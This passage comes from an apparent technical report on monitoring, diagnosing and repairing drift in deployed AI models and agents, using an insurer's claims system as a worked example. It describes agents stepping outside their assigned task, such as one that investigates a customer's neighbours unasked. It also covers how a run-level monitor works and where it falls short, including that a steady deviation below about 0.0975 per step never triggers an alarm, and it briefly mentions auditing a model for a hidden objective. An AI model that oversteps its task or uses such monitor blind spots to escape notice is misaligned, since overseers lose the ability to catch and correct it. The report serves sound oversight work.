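| Coordination between agents | 25% | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each keeps to its role |
| Limits of behaviour | 20% | Length of answers; new types of error; how often a person has to step in |

The index is the weighted average of the four groups. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the reference period and counts an agent as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions.

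The measures are useful, and an operator could record most of them from ordinary logs, but the single index that combines them is less useful. Suppose people have to correct everything the insurer's agent does, so the last measure falls from 1 to 0 while the others stay at 1. That measure carries a third of a 20% weight, so the index falls only to 0.93, which doesn't trigger an alarm. An agent that has always made the same errors would score 1.

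The fall in task success comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it is not evidence about deployed agents. Rath modelled the behaviour of systems such as GPT-4 and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. Such a simulation can show what would follow if agents drifted in the assumed way, but not whether they do. The paper's small p-values don't change this, because they concern differences between simulated groups. The comparison is also partly circular, because it sets workflows with a low index against workflows with a high one, and the index already includes errors and human corrections.

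One remedy Rath proposes is to summarise the agent's history at regular intervals, which cut drift by 52% in the simulation. But in experiments with real models by Chen and by Zhang and colleagues, summarising was a cause of the problem.

### Monitoring a whole run

Every step of a drifting run can look reasonable by itself. An agent that reads a customer's policy, then the customer's earlier claims, then the neighbours' claims has used a permitted tool correctly three times, but nobody asked it to investigate the neighbours. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, propose a monitor that compares the run so far with the task the user assigned. It tracks three things:

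- Role: does the agent stay within what the user authorised?
- Goal: is it still pursuing the user's objective?
- Evidence: do its actions rest on information that it received or observed?

Before the run, a language model lists what the agent has to accomplish and what would count as proof. After each step, the language model answers a fixed set of questions about that step. Ordinary software converts the answers into a deviation u between 0 and about 1, and updates a running score:

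s_t = 0.85 s_(t−1) + u_t

The monitor raises an alarm when the score s reaches 0.65, and a few other rules can also trigger one. A single large deviation triggers an alarm immediately. A steady deviation of 0.2 per step triggers one at the fifth step, and a steady deviation of 0.1 takes 23 steps. A steady deviation below 0.0975 never triggers one, because the score loses 15% of its value at each step and levels off below the threshold.

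He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 recorded runs of desktop, financial and medical-record tasks. Of these, 80 were normal, 81 departed from the task at a known step, and 87 contained work that only looked useful, such as further checks after the task was complete. Adding up the results for the two better language models gives:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting runs caught | 78 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
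| Runs with useless work caught | 27 of 87 | 32 of 87 |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged | 2 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Most alarms came at the step where the drift began or one step later. The monitor was much worse at detecting useless work, except on desktop tasks, where the screen shows whether a job is finished. GPT-4o caught 30 of 31 runs with useless work on desktop tasks but only 2 of 56 in the other two areas. Paying claims is probably closer to the desktop tasks, because a bank record shows whether a payment went through.

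The researchers constructed the drifting runs, which averaged about eight steps, like the other runs. In their detailed example, the agent departs from its task abruptly. The test therefore provides little evidence about slow drift over hundreds of steps. The monitor also uses more than 30,000 tokens per run, so an insurer with 10,000 runs a day would use over 300 million tokens daily.

### Why most alarms can be false

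About half the runs in the drift test were drifting. In real use the share is probably much smaller, and then even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real follows the same formula as the share of the claims model's referrals that are right. If d is the share of runs that drift, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of normal runs that it flags, it equals

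dc / (dc + (1 − d) f)

Suppose the monitor catches 93% of drifting runs and wrongly flags 4.2% of normal ones. These figures are close to the weakest results that He and colleagues report for the two better models. (Their own "93%" is an F1 score, which combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that are real. The 4.2% is one false alarm in 24 normal desktop runs.) For 10,000 runs a day:

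| Runs that drift | Drifting runs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,650 | 210 | 96% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 930 | 378 | 71% |
| 100 (1%) | 93 | 416 | 18% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 420 | 2% |

If 1% of runs drift, the insurer's staff must check 509 alarms a day to find 93 real ones. That is still far less work than checking all 10,000 runs, but people who find nothing wrong four times out of five may stop looking carefully.

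For half the alarms to be real at that rate of drift, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.94% of normal runs. GPT-4o raised no false alarms in 80 runs, but that is too few to show its rate is this low. A monitor that wrongly flags 3% of normal runs would still raise no false alarms in 80 of them about one time in eleven. To be reasonably confident, the insurer would need about 320 normal runs with no false alarms, and those runs should come from its own agent's work.

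## From alarm to repair, and who must act

After an alarm, the errors continue until someone repairs the fault. If the claims model's error rate has risen from 5% to 8%, the insurer has 300 extra errors a day until then. The repair time runs from detection until the fault stops causing new errors. In the CUSUM example, the fault began on day 7 and the alarm came on day 13, after about 2,100 extra errors. If the repair takes three days, the total rises to about 3,000.

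### Confirming the alarm and limiting the damage

The insurer has to rule out a false alarm. From day 7 to day 13 the auditors found 56 errors in 700 claims, or 8%, where 35 would be normal. This comparison exaggerates the evidence, because the analyst chose to start at day 7 because errors rose then. A new sample of 383 claims, nearly four times the auditors' usual daily load, would avoid this problem, and 27 or more errors in it would confirm the rise. The insurer should also check the auditors' marks on old, settled claims, because a new and stricter auditor would set off the same alarm.

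The insurer can limit the damage before it knows the cause. It can return to an earlier version of the system or send some claims to people. Its adjusters normally handle 1,000 claims a day, so they can't take all 10,000, but they may be able to take one troublesome type. The insurer can also add a temporary correction to the model's output. Banks call this an overlay, a term also used in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. An overlay needs an owner and an end date, or it may stay in place after the repair and correct for an error that no longer exists.

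### Finding the cause

Three of the faults described earlier each raised errors from 500 to 800 a day: a surge of unfamiliar claims, a new regulation on storm claims, and a raised cut-off for referrals. The daily error count is the same for all three, but other evidence is not:

| | Surge of unfamiliar claims | New regulation on storm claims | Raised cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of claims | Unfamiliar share rises from 10% to 40% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
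| Claims referred per day | May rise or fall | 1,000, as before | 400 |
| Saved claims, run again | Same answers | Same answers | Different answers |
| Extra errors in the audit | Among unfamiliar claims | Storm claims wrongly passed as routine | Missed investigations of many kinds |
| Quick way to limit the damage | Refer the least certain unfamiliar claims | Refer every storm claim above the legal amount | Restore the old cut-off |
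| Lasting repair | Label unfamiliar claims and retrain | Relabel old storm claims and retrain | Restore the old cut-off |

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the fault. Its running figure g was last at zero on day 6, so the fault probably began around day 7, and an engineer can look for anything that changed then. The search is easy if every team records its changes in one log. If the cut-off is in one department's settings and a supplier holds the model's version history, the search may take longer than the repair.

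### Matching the repair to the cause

**Software changes.** If someone changed the system, the usual repair is to undo the change. The engineer has to restore everything that changed at the same time, including prompts, settings and data filters, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. If an organisation rents its model, the provider may no longer offer the old version.

**Changed input mix.** After covariate shift, developers can retrain on the old cases and give each one the weight

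w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Unfamiliar claims have risen from 10% to 40% of the total, so reweighting counts each old unfamiliar claim 0.4/0.1 = 4 times and each old familiar claim 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 times. Mistakes then count in the new proportions during training, but reweighting adds no information about unfamiliar claims. It also makes the training set less informative overall. The effective number of cases, a standard measure calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 1,000 to 500 for every 1,000 old claims. Labelling more unfamiliar claims is slower but usually better.

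**Label shift.** The model's ranking of claims can stay as it is. Only its probabilities are wrong, and developers can recalibrate them by adjusting the log-odds:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = a + b ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the old probability that a claim needs investigation and q is the new one. The number a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b spreads them out or draws them together. When the share of claims that need investigation doubles from 11% to 22%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.28, so b stays at 1 and a is ln 2.28, or about 0.83. A claim that had a 20% probability now has a 36% probability, so it goes to an adjuster if the insurer refers everything above 30%.

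This kind of recalibration wouldn't repair the concept drift caused by the storm regulation, because it keeps the claims in the same order and the storm claims would still be near the bottom. To repair it, developers need labels that follow the new rule.

To correct learned bias, developers have to replace the labels before they retrain the model, as in the trial with the health-care software. For the overzealous district, that means having outsiders rejudge a set of old files.

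Sometimes there are too few labels to repair the model, and human reviewers have to decide the affected cases until there are enough. Their decisions become the new labels, so the insurer should give the reviewers the current rules and hide the model's answer from them.

### Why retraining on recent data can fail

Retraining on the latest data would do almost nothing to repair the drift caused by the storm regulation, although it can seem like a repair for any kind of drift. Suppose the insurer retrains on day 13 with a year of claims. The year contains about 109,500 storm claims of the affected type, only 2,100 of which arrived after the regulation took effect. Even if all 2,100 had correct labels, 98% of the examples would still be labeled with the old answer.

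Most of the 2,100 claims have no correct label, because nobody reopened the files after the insurer paid. If the training software treats a paid claim without complaints as correctly paid, retraining reinforces the model's mistake. Because the regulation is explicit, the insurer can avoid this with a short program that finds every old storm claim above the legal amount and changes its label to "investigate".

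A shorter window of training data would contain a larger share of new cases, but it would drop old patterns that may return. The training data for a model retrained in July on the previous 30 days would include hardly any cases of burst pipes.

Retraining can also undo a model's success. In the earlier hospital example, treatment kept 40 of the 100 flagged patients well. Suppose treatment improves and keeps 90 well, so that the records show such patients deteriorating only 10% of the time. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients are low-risk and stops flagging them, so they no longer get the treatment that made them look safe. To avoid this, developers have to record which patients received treatment and account for its effect, which is difficult if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags.

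### Scheduled, triggered and continual updating

An operator can update a model on a schedule, when an alarm goes off, or continually as labels arrive. With a quarterly schedule, a fault that begins at a random time lasts about 45 days on average before the next update. At 300 extra errors a day, that comes to 13,500, compared with 3,000 if the insurer reacts to the CUSUM alarm and repairs the fault in three days. The schedule's one advantage is that it doesn't depend on the alarm, so a quarterly update could still correct a rise from 5% to 6% that might never set off the CUSUM.

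Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have long known that predicted risks become less accurate as patients and treatments change. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every form of updating tested was better than leaving the model alone. Recalibration did best when updates were frequent and used the most recent data. Refitting the whole model and using statistical tests to choose how far to update never did better than recalibration, and refitting often needed substantially more data to do as well.

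This is probably because the methods have to estimate different numbers of quantities. By a standard approximation, estimating k numbers from n cases adds an error of about k/(2n) to a model's average log loss, a common measure of how good its probabilities are. Recalibration estimates one or two numbers, while refitting a model with 50 coefficients estimates 50, so refitting needs about 25 times as many cases as a two-number recalibration to keep this error equally small. Refitting is worth the extra data only if the relation between particular inputs and the outcome has changed.

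The same noise can make an unnecessary update harmful. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patient populations in which the rate of deaths or other events rose, fell or stayed constant. When the rate stayed constant, updated models were slightly less well calibrated than the original model. When it changed, the original model's average predicted risk moved further from the truth at each step. In the falling-rate scenario, a quarterly method that blends new data with earlier estimates gave the best results, but the other updating methods were within 0.02 of it on the scale of *a* in the formula above. For this kind of drift, updating the model mattered far more than the choice of updating method.

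In the simulations with changing rates, all the methods, including no updating, ended with the same average C-index of 0.81. The C-index measures how well a model ranks patients, much like AUROC. A hospital that tracked only ranking would have concluded that its old model was fine, while the risk estimates it gave doctors were increasingly wrong.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested triggered updating on COVID-19 patients in New York City. Software checked the models' calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the models whenever the error passed a threshold. For all three model types tested, the updated models did better than the originals throughout the pandemic's waves. This is good evidence for updating during rapid change, but it doesn't show that triggered updates are better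 than scheduled ones, because the comparison was with the original models. The models predicted 28-day survival, so in live use the newest complete label would always be four weeks old.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for going further and updating models continually as new patients arrive, to shorten the time between noticing a decline and correcting it. This would suit a hospital where change is slow and labels are fast and reliable. But faulty labels would also reach the model quickly, with no pause for a person to notice them. The operator would also have no fixed version to return to without saving copies. In Han and Qu's weather forecasts, automatic adjustments made the errors grow out of control.

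A sensible policy for the insurer is to investigate every alarm, recalibrate when the evidence points to label shift, and retrain only with labels that fit the cause. It could also review the model every quarter for slow decline, without having to change it. It should check every update separately for each group, since an update can widen the gap between groups, as one did in the study of surgical patients.

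### Shadow running and canary release

A new version can be worse than the one it replaces, so operators test it before relying on it. In shadow running, the new version processes the same live cases as the old one, but only the old version's answers take effect. In a canary release, the new version decides a small share of live cases.

Shadow running needs few labels because auditors can ignore the claims on which the old and new versions agree. Suppose the new version would be wrong on 8% of claims instead of 5%, and the two versions disagree on 400 of the day's 10,000 claims. Each claim has only two possible answers, so exactly one version is right in each disagreement. The old version must be right in 350 of them and the new one in 50, which accounts for the new version's 300 extra errors.

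If reviewers check 20 of the disagreements without knowing which version gave which answer, they will side with the old version 17 or 18 times on average. An insurer that rejects the new version when reviewers prefer the old one in at least 15 of the 20 cases would catch this fault about 97% of the time and reject an equally good version only about 2% of the time. The ordinary audit needs 383 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise.

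Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the new answers, because customers never see them. With a language model, some disagreements between the two versions are only random variation. With an agent, the two versions can't both pay the same claim, so the shadow version needs a simulated bank, and after a few steps the two may be working in different situations.

A canary release tests the new version under real conditions and limits the damage. A 1% canary gives it 100 of the insurer's claims a day. To see how small a fault this can reveal in one day, suppose that auditors check all 100 and use the same standards as before, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. The alarm level is

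c = 0.05 + 1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.086

and the smallest detectable error rate p satisfies

p − 0.842 √( p(1 − p) / 100 ) = 0.086

which gives p ≈ 0.112. A 1% canary can therefore reliably reveal only a fault that more than doubles the error rate, from 5% to about 11%. In whole numbers, the alarm goes off at nine errors, and the chance of a false alarm is about 6%. Larger canaries can detect smaller faults:

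| Share of claims | Claims to audit | Smallest error rate detectable in a day | Extra errors that day at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 11.2% | 6 |
| 5% | 500 | 7.6% | 13 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.8% | 18 |

These figures depend on checking every canary claim. The insurer's usual random audit would include only one of them a day, so a team that releases a canary and watches the normal dashboard learns almost nothing about accuracy.

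A small canary is more useful if the insurer leaves it running. A rise to 8% takes about four days to detect at 100 audits a day, with or without a canary. But in that time the fault causes about 12 extra errors if the new version handles 1% of claims, compared with about 1,200 if it handles all of them. Large changes in behaviour can show up sooner, without labels. If the new version had the wrong cut-off and referred 4% of claims instead of 10%, an alarm set to go off at five or fewer referrals out of 100 claims would catch the fault on the first day about 80% of the time.

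The insurer has to choose the canary claims at random. If it tries the new version in one quiet branch office, a difference in errors may come from the office rather than the new version. Rare cases are still a problem with random selection, as they are in the daily audit.

After the full release, the insurer also has to check that the repair worked. With the same test standards, confirming that the error rate has fallen from 8% back to 5% takes about 440 labels, or four to five days of audits. If the repaired model settles at 6%, someone has to decide whether to accept that. Changing the monitor's normal level to 6% without that decision would hide the remaining fault.

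### Correcting past decisions

Once the repaired system is running, the insurer still has ten days of wrong decisions in its files. How easily it can find them depends on what caused them.

The storm claims are easy to find. A database search for storm claims above the legal amount since day 7 returns all 3,000.

The raised cut-off is harder, because the number of extra errors is misleading. Errors rose by a net 300 a day because there were 450 more missed investigations and 150 fewer needless referrals. To find the missed claims, the insurer can apply the old cut-off to the saved scores and list the claims that it would have referred but the new one did not. Over ten days that gives 6,000 claims, of which 4,500 needed investigation.

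No such list exists for the surge of unfamiliar claims. The model decided 40,000 of them in ten days and got about 5,600 wrong. The adjusters would need 40 normal working days to review them all, so the insurer would probably start with the largest payments and the least certain answers, and accept that it will miss some errors.

Correcting a file doesn't necessarily undo the harm. The insurer can reopen a claim that it paid too quickly, but the money may be gone. It can pay an honest customer whose claim it delayed, perhaps with interest, but the customer may already have borrowed money for the repairs. An agent's actions can be even harder to reverse. The wrong decision may also have spread to other systems, such as those that list suspected fraudsters or set the price of next year's policy. If the decision stays in the training data, the next version of the model may learn it as a correct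 answer.

Learned bias creates the largest backlog. At 100 needless referrals a day, the district accumulates 36,500 in a year, and finding the affected customers may require records from years ago.

### What organisations lack when the alarm comes

Many organisations are not ready to follow these steps. For the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes. Several of the problems they identified would each delay a particular stage of the insurer's response.

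Some organisations have no baseline for performance. Participants asked whether anyone had established one, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. Without a baseline, the insurer couldn't tell whether eight errors in 100 claims was unusual. Participants also raised the lack of reliable correct answers, which makes it hard to confirm that an alarm is real or that a repair has worked.

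Fragmented logs slow the search for a cause. When an AI system runs on many machines and services, each may keep its own records, and engineers struggle to combine them into one account of what happened. In systems with several agents, communication delays can make it impossible to record what all of them were doing at one moment.

Even a clear alarm may not lead to action. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* suggests naming a "drift owner" who has to raise the alarm. It also suggests agreeing in advance on when to act, such as pausing a rollout if staff override 30% of the system's answers. The owner also needs the authority to stop the system, including at weekends.

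Rao and colleagues collected opinions, mostly from people with a professional interest in monitoring, and focused particularly on generative AI, so their work doesn't show how common these problems are. They did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

Survey figures are limited evidence of how well organisations monitor and govern AI. TechTarget cites a 2025 survey by Pacific.ai in which only 48% of organisations reported monitoring their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and a Deloitte report that puts the share with mature governance of autonomous AI at 21%. TechTarget doesn't say whom either company asked, how many answered, or what counted as monitoring or as mature. Both companies sell services in this field. Respondents also judge their own organisations, so a firm that checks only whether its servers respond might still answer yes. The share that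 could detect a rise from 5% to 8% may well be below 48%, but neither figure measures that ability.

### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties, though most of them do not yet apply. They concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Three articles bear directly on drift:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning after release, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.
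- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the developer's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

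The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first two. The date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

Article 72 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The regulation doesn't list it among the postponed provisions, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

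Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage companies from making repairs, because replacing a faulty model might bring the system under the Act. The article doesn't specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant change.

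These duties probably would not apply to the claims model in any case, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the sorting of claims for car and property damage. Another part of the regulation could still help the insurer, because it allows developers and deployers of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

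In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can delay repairs. A 2022 law lets it submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can, for example, retrain the model on images from new scanners without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The plans are optional, and an unforeseen repair may still need a new application.

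US banks have guidance instead of binding rules. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. In its version, the Federal Reserve describes ongoing monitoring as sound practice and expects banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that no longer performs as it should. It also recommends review by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. The regulators consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

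The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to request information about these systems. By October the regulators were questioning banks about how they monitor, audit and shut down AI agents, according to a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that it covers records that let a bank reconstruct an AI system's important actions, and procedures for suspending the system or reversing harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements, but a bank can now expect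 an examiner to ask about these records and procedures.

### When developer and deployer are different firms

Suppose the insurer bought the claims model from a software developer. The insurer has the claim files, the audits, the customers' complaints and its own cut-off, while the developer has the training data, the weights and the history of updates. If saved claims suddenly get different answers, the insurer can prove that something changed, but only the developer can find out what. If a new regulation makes old answers wrong, the developer may learn of it only when a customer complains.

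Rao and colleagues found this division throughout their material. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see the data or components behind them. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent a developer from looking. Rao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Auditing a model's answers alone may therefore not be enough to trace a learned bias to its source.

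Sharing evidence would also speed up detection. An insurer with 100 audits a day needs about a month to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. If 20 such insurers use the same model and share their audit results with its developer, the developer receives 2,000 results a day and can detect a rise that affects them all in less than two days. A fault at only one insurer would barely change the pooled figures, so each insurer still needs its own monitor.

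Under the AI Act, deployers will have to pass relevant information to developers, who will have to collect and analyse it. The US bank guidance tells banks to monitor purchased models even when the vendor won't disclose the code or data. During an incident, the insurer most needs notice of every update, access to the previous version, and a named engineer at the developer who has to respond. Neither the Act nor the guidance provides these, so the insurer has to negotiate them in the contract before the first alarm.

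## Why unnoticed errors cost more when agents act

A fault does harm from the day it begins until someone repairs it. For a system that makes many similar decisions, the total is roughly

harm = N × Δe × u × c × (D + R)

where

- N is the number of actions per day
- Δe is the extra error rate that the fault causes
- u is the share of errors that nobody reverses before they take effect
- c is the average cost of an error that takes effect
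- D is the detection delay and R the repair time, both in days

Suppose a fault raises the insurer's error rate from 5% to 8%, nobody reverses any errors, detection takes four days and repair takes three. The fault then causes 10,000 × 0.03 × 1 × 7 = 2,100 extra errors. If each costs $200, the harm is $420,000.

The argument that unnoticed errors do more harm when AI agents act rests on four claims: agents' actions take effect before anyone reviews them, errors accumulate over a long task, copies of one model share its faults, and wrong outputs enter records that other systems rely on. Each claim has some supporting evidence and some exceptions.

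### Review as a filter and a source of labels

Suppose the insurer employs reviewers who check every decision before it takes effect and reverse 80% of the wrong ones. When errors rise from 500 to 800 a day, only 60 of the 300 extra errors get through. The reviewers' corrections also serve as labels, and their number rises from 400 to 640 a day. That number usually varies by only about 20 by chance, so the insurer can notice the fault on the first day.

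Now suppose an agent decides and pays without them, and the insurer keeps only its daily audit of 100 claims:

| | Reviewers check every decision | Agent acts alone, 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors that take effect each day | 60 | 300 |
| Detection delay | 1 day | about 4 days |
| Extra errors before detection | 60 | 1,200 |
| Extra errors if repair takes three more days | 240 | 2,100 |

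The agent does 20 times as much harm before detection, because losing the filter multiplies the harm by five and losing the labels multiplies it by four. When the table includes repair time, which is the same in both cases, the ratio falls to about nine.

These numbers assume that the reviewers see every claim, that someone counts their reversals, and that the reviewers don't share the model's mistakes. At two minutes per claim, reviewing 10,000 claims a day takes 333 hours, or the full working day of about 42 people. Many organisations would buy an agent to avoid paying for that labour.

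The reviewers also have to stay attentive. Suppose they tire, and the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 50% just as the error rate rises to 8%. They then reverse 400 of the 800 daily errors, the same number as before. The insurer sees no change in reversals, but uncaught errors have risen from 100 to 400 a day.

Reviewers who defer to the software catch few of its errors, even when they are not tired. In the health-care study, doctors made the final decision on many patients but corrected little of the software's racial bias.

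### A company where code outgrew review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company when AI increased the amount of work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that another developer normally reviews before the author merges it.

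The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The main changes were:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
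| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The percentages therefore understate the increase in pull requests without human review. Out of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were later 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

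Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and for some faults it is good evidence. If a change stops customers from logging in, they will complain whether or not anyone reviewed the code.

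But a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so

share reverted = share with a defect × share of defects noticed

Suppose 4% of a company's changes have a serious defect, and people notice half of those defects and revert the changes. The company reverts 2% of its changes. If the share with a defect rises to 6% and people notice only a third, the company still reverts 2%. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that quality held steady, or that quality fell while fewer people looked. It is especially weak evidence about security holes and rare miscalculations, which can sit in code for a long time without causing a complaint. He et al. acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

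Review became thinner because there was more code of every kind to review, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less attention. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The company had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may have had a different experience.

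*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can explain only part of their low rate.

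### Errors that accumulate over a long task

An agent that pays a claim may take dozens of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a run without any error is pᵗ after t steps:

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% of runs flawless | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% |

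One extra error per 100 steps lowers the share of flawless 100-step runs by 24 percentage points, so a Δe of 0.01 per step in the harm formula becomes a Δe of 0.24 per run. The drop is largest for runs of about 70 steps. It is small at 500 steps because almost no runs of that length were flawless even before the decline.

Errors that accumulate can also be detected sooner. With the test standards used for the claims audit, an auditor needs about 22 completed runs to detect a rise in the share of failed runs from 63% to 87%. This works only if the auditor checks the actual result, such as the bank record.

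The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent across steps. Suppose instead that 90% of runs contain no errors, and in the other 10% one step in ten goes wrong. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but 90% of runs are flawless, compared with 37% when errors are independent. If the share of bad runs doubles, average reliability falls to 98%, but 80% of runs are still flawless. When errors cluster, the same decline in per-step reliability spoils far fewer additional runs.

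Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether reliability stays constant during a task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have been free of errors at that point.

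To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models performed well over long histories but were still less accurate when those histories contained errors.

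Self-conditioning starts only after a run's first error, so it makes faulty runs worse but can't make them more common. For the insurer, the number of spoiled claims would stay the same, but each might contain several mistakes instead of one.

Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The best of them, GPT-5, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than handling an insurance claim, so a real agent's error rate per step is probably higher.

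### The dispute over failure rates during a task

Evidence from more realistic tasks comes mainly from METR, a research organisation that measures how well agents complete tasks of different lengths, defined by how long a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results fit a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

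This is another form of the independent-steps calculation. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and for every model the best fit was a falling rate. If that is right, the half-life rule underestimates an agent's chance of success on tasks much longer than its half-life and overestimates it on much shorter ones.

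Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of 1,000 tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance, then 110 of them (11%) fail at the first step. After ten steps, about 409 easy tasks and 54 hard ones are still going, and about 4% of them fail at the next step. The average failure rate has fallen by more than half because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though each remaining task is as likely to fail at the next step as it was at the first.

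Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the two to be equally likely when the rate falls during a task, the longer task must be more than twice as long, and when the rate rises, less than twice as long. In METR's records, no model's results clearly suggested a falling rate. In an older set of records, the results for the five most capable models suggested a rising rate. In a newer set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

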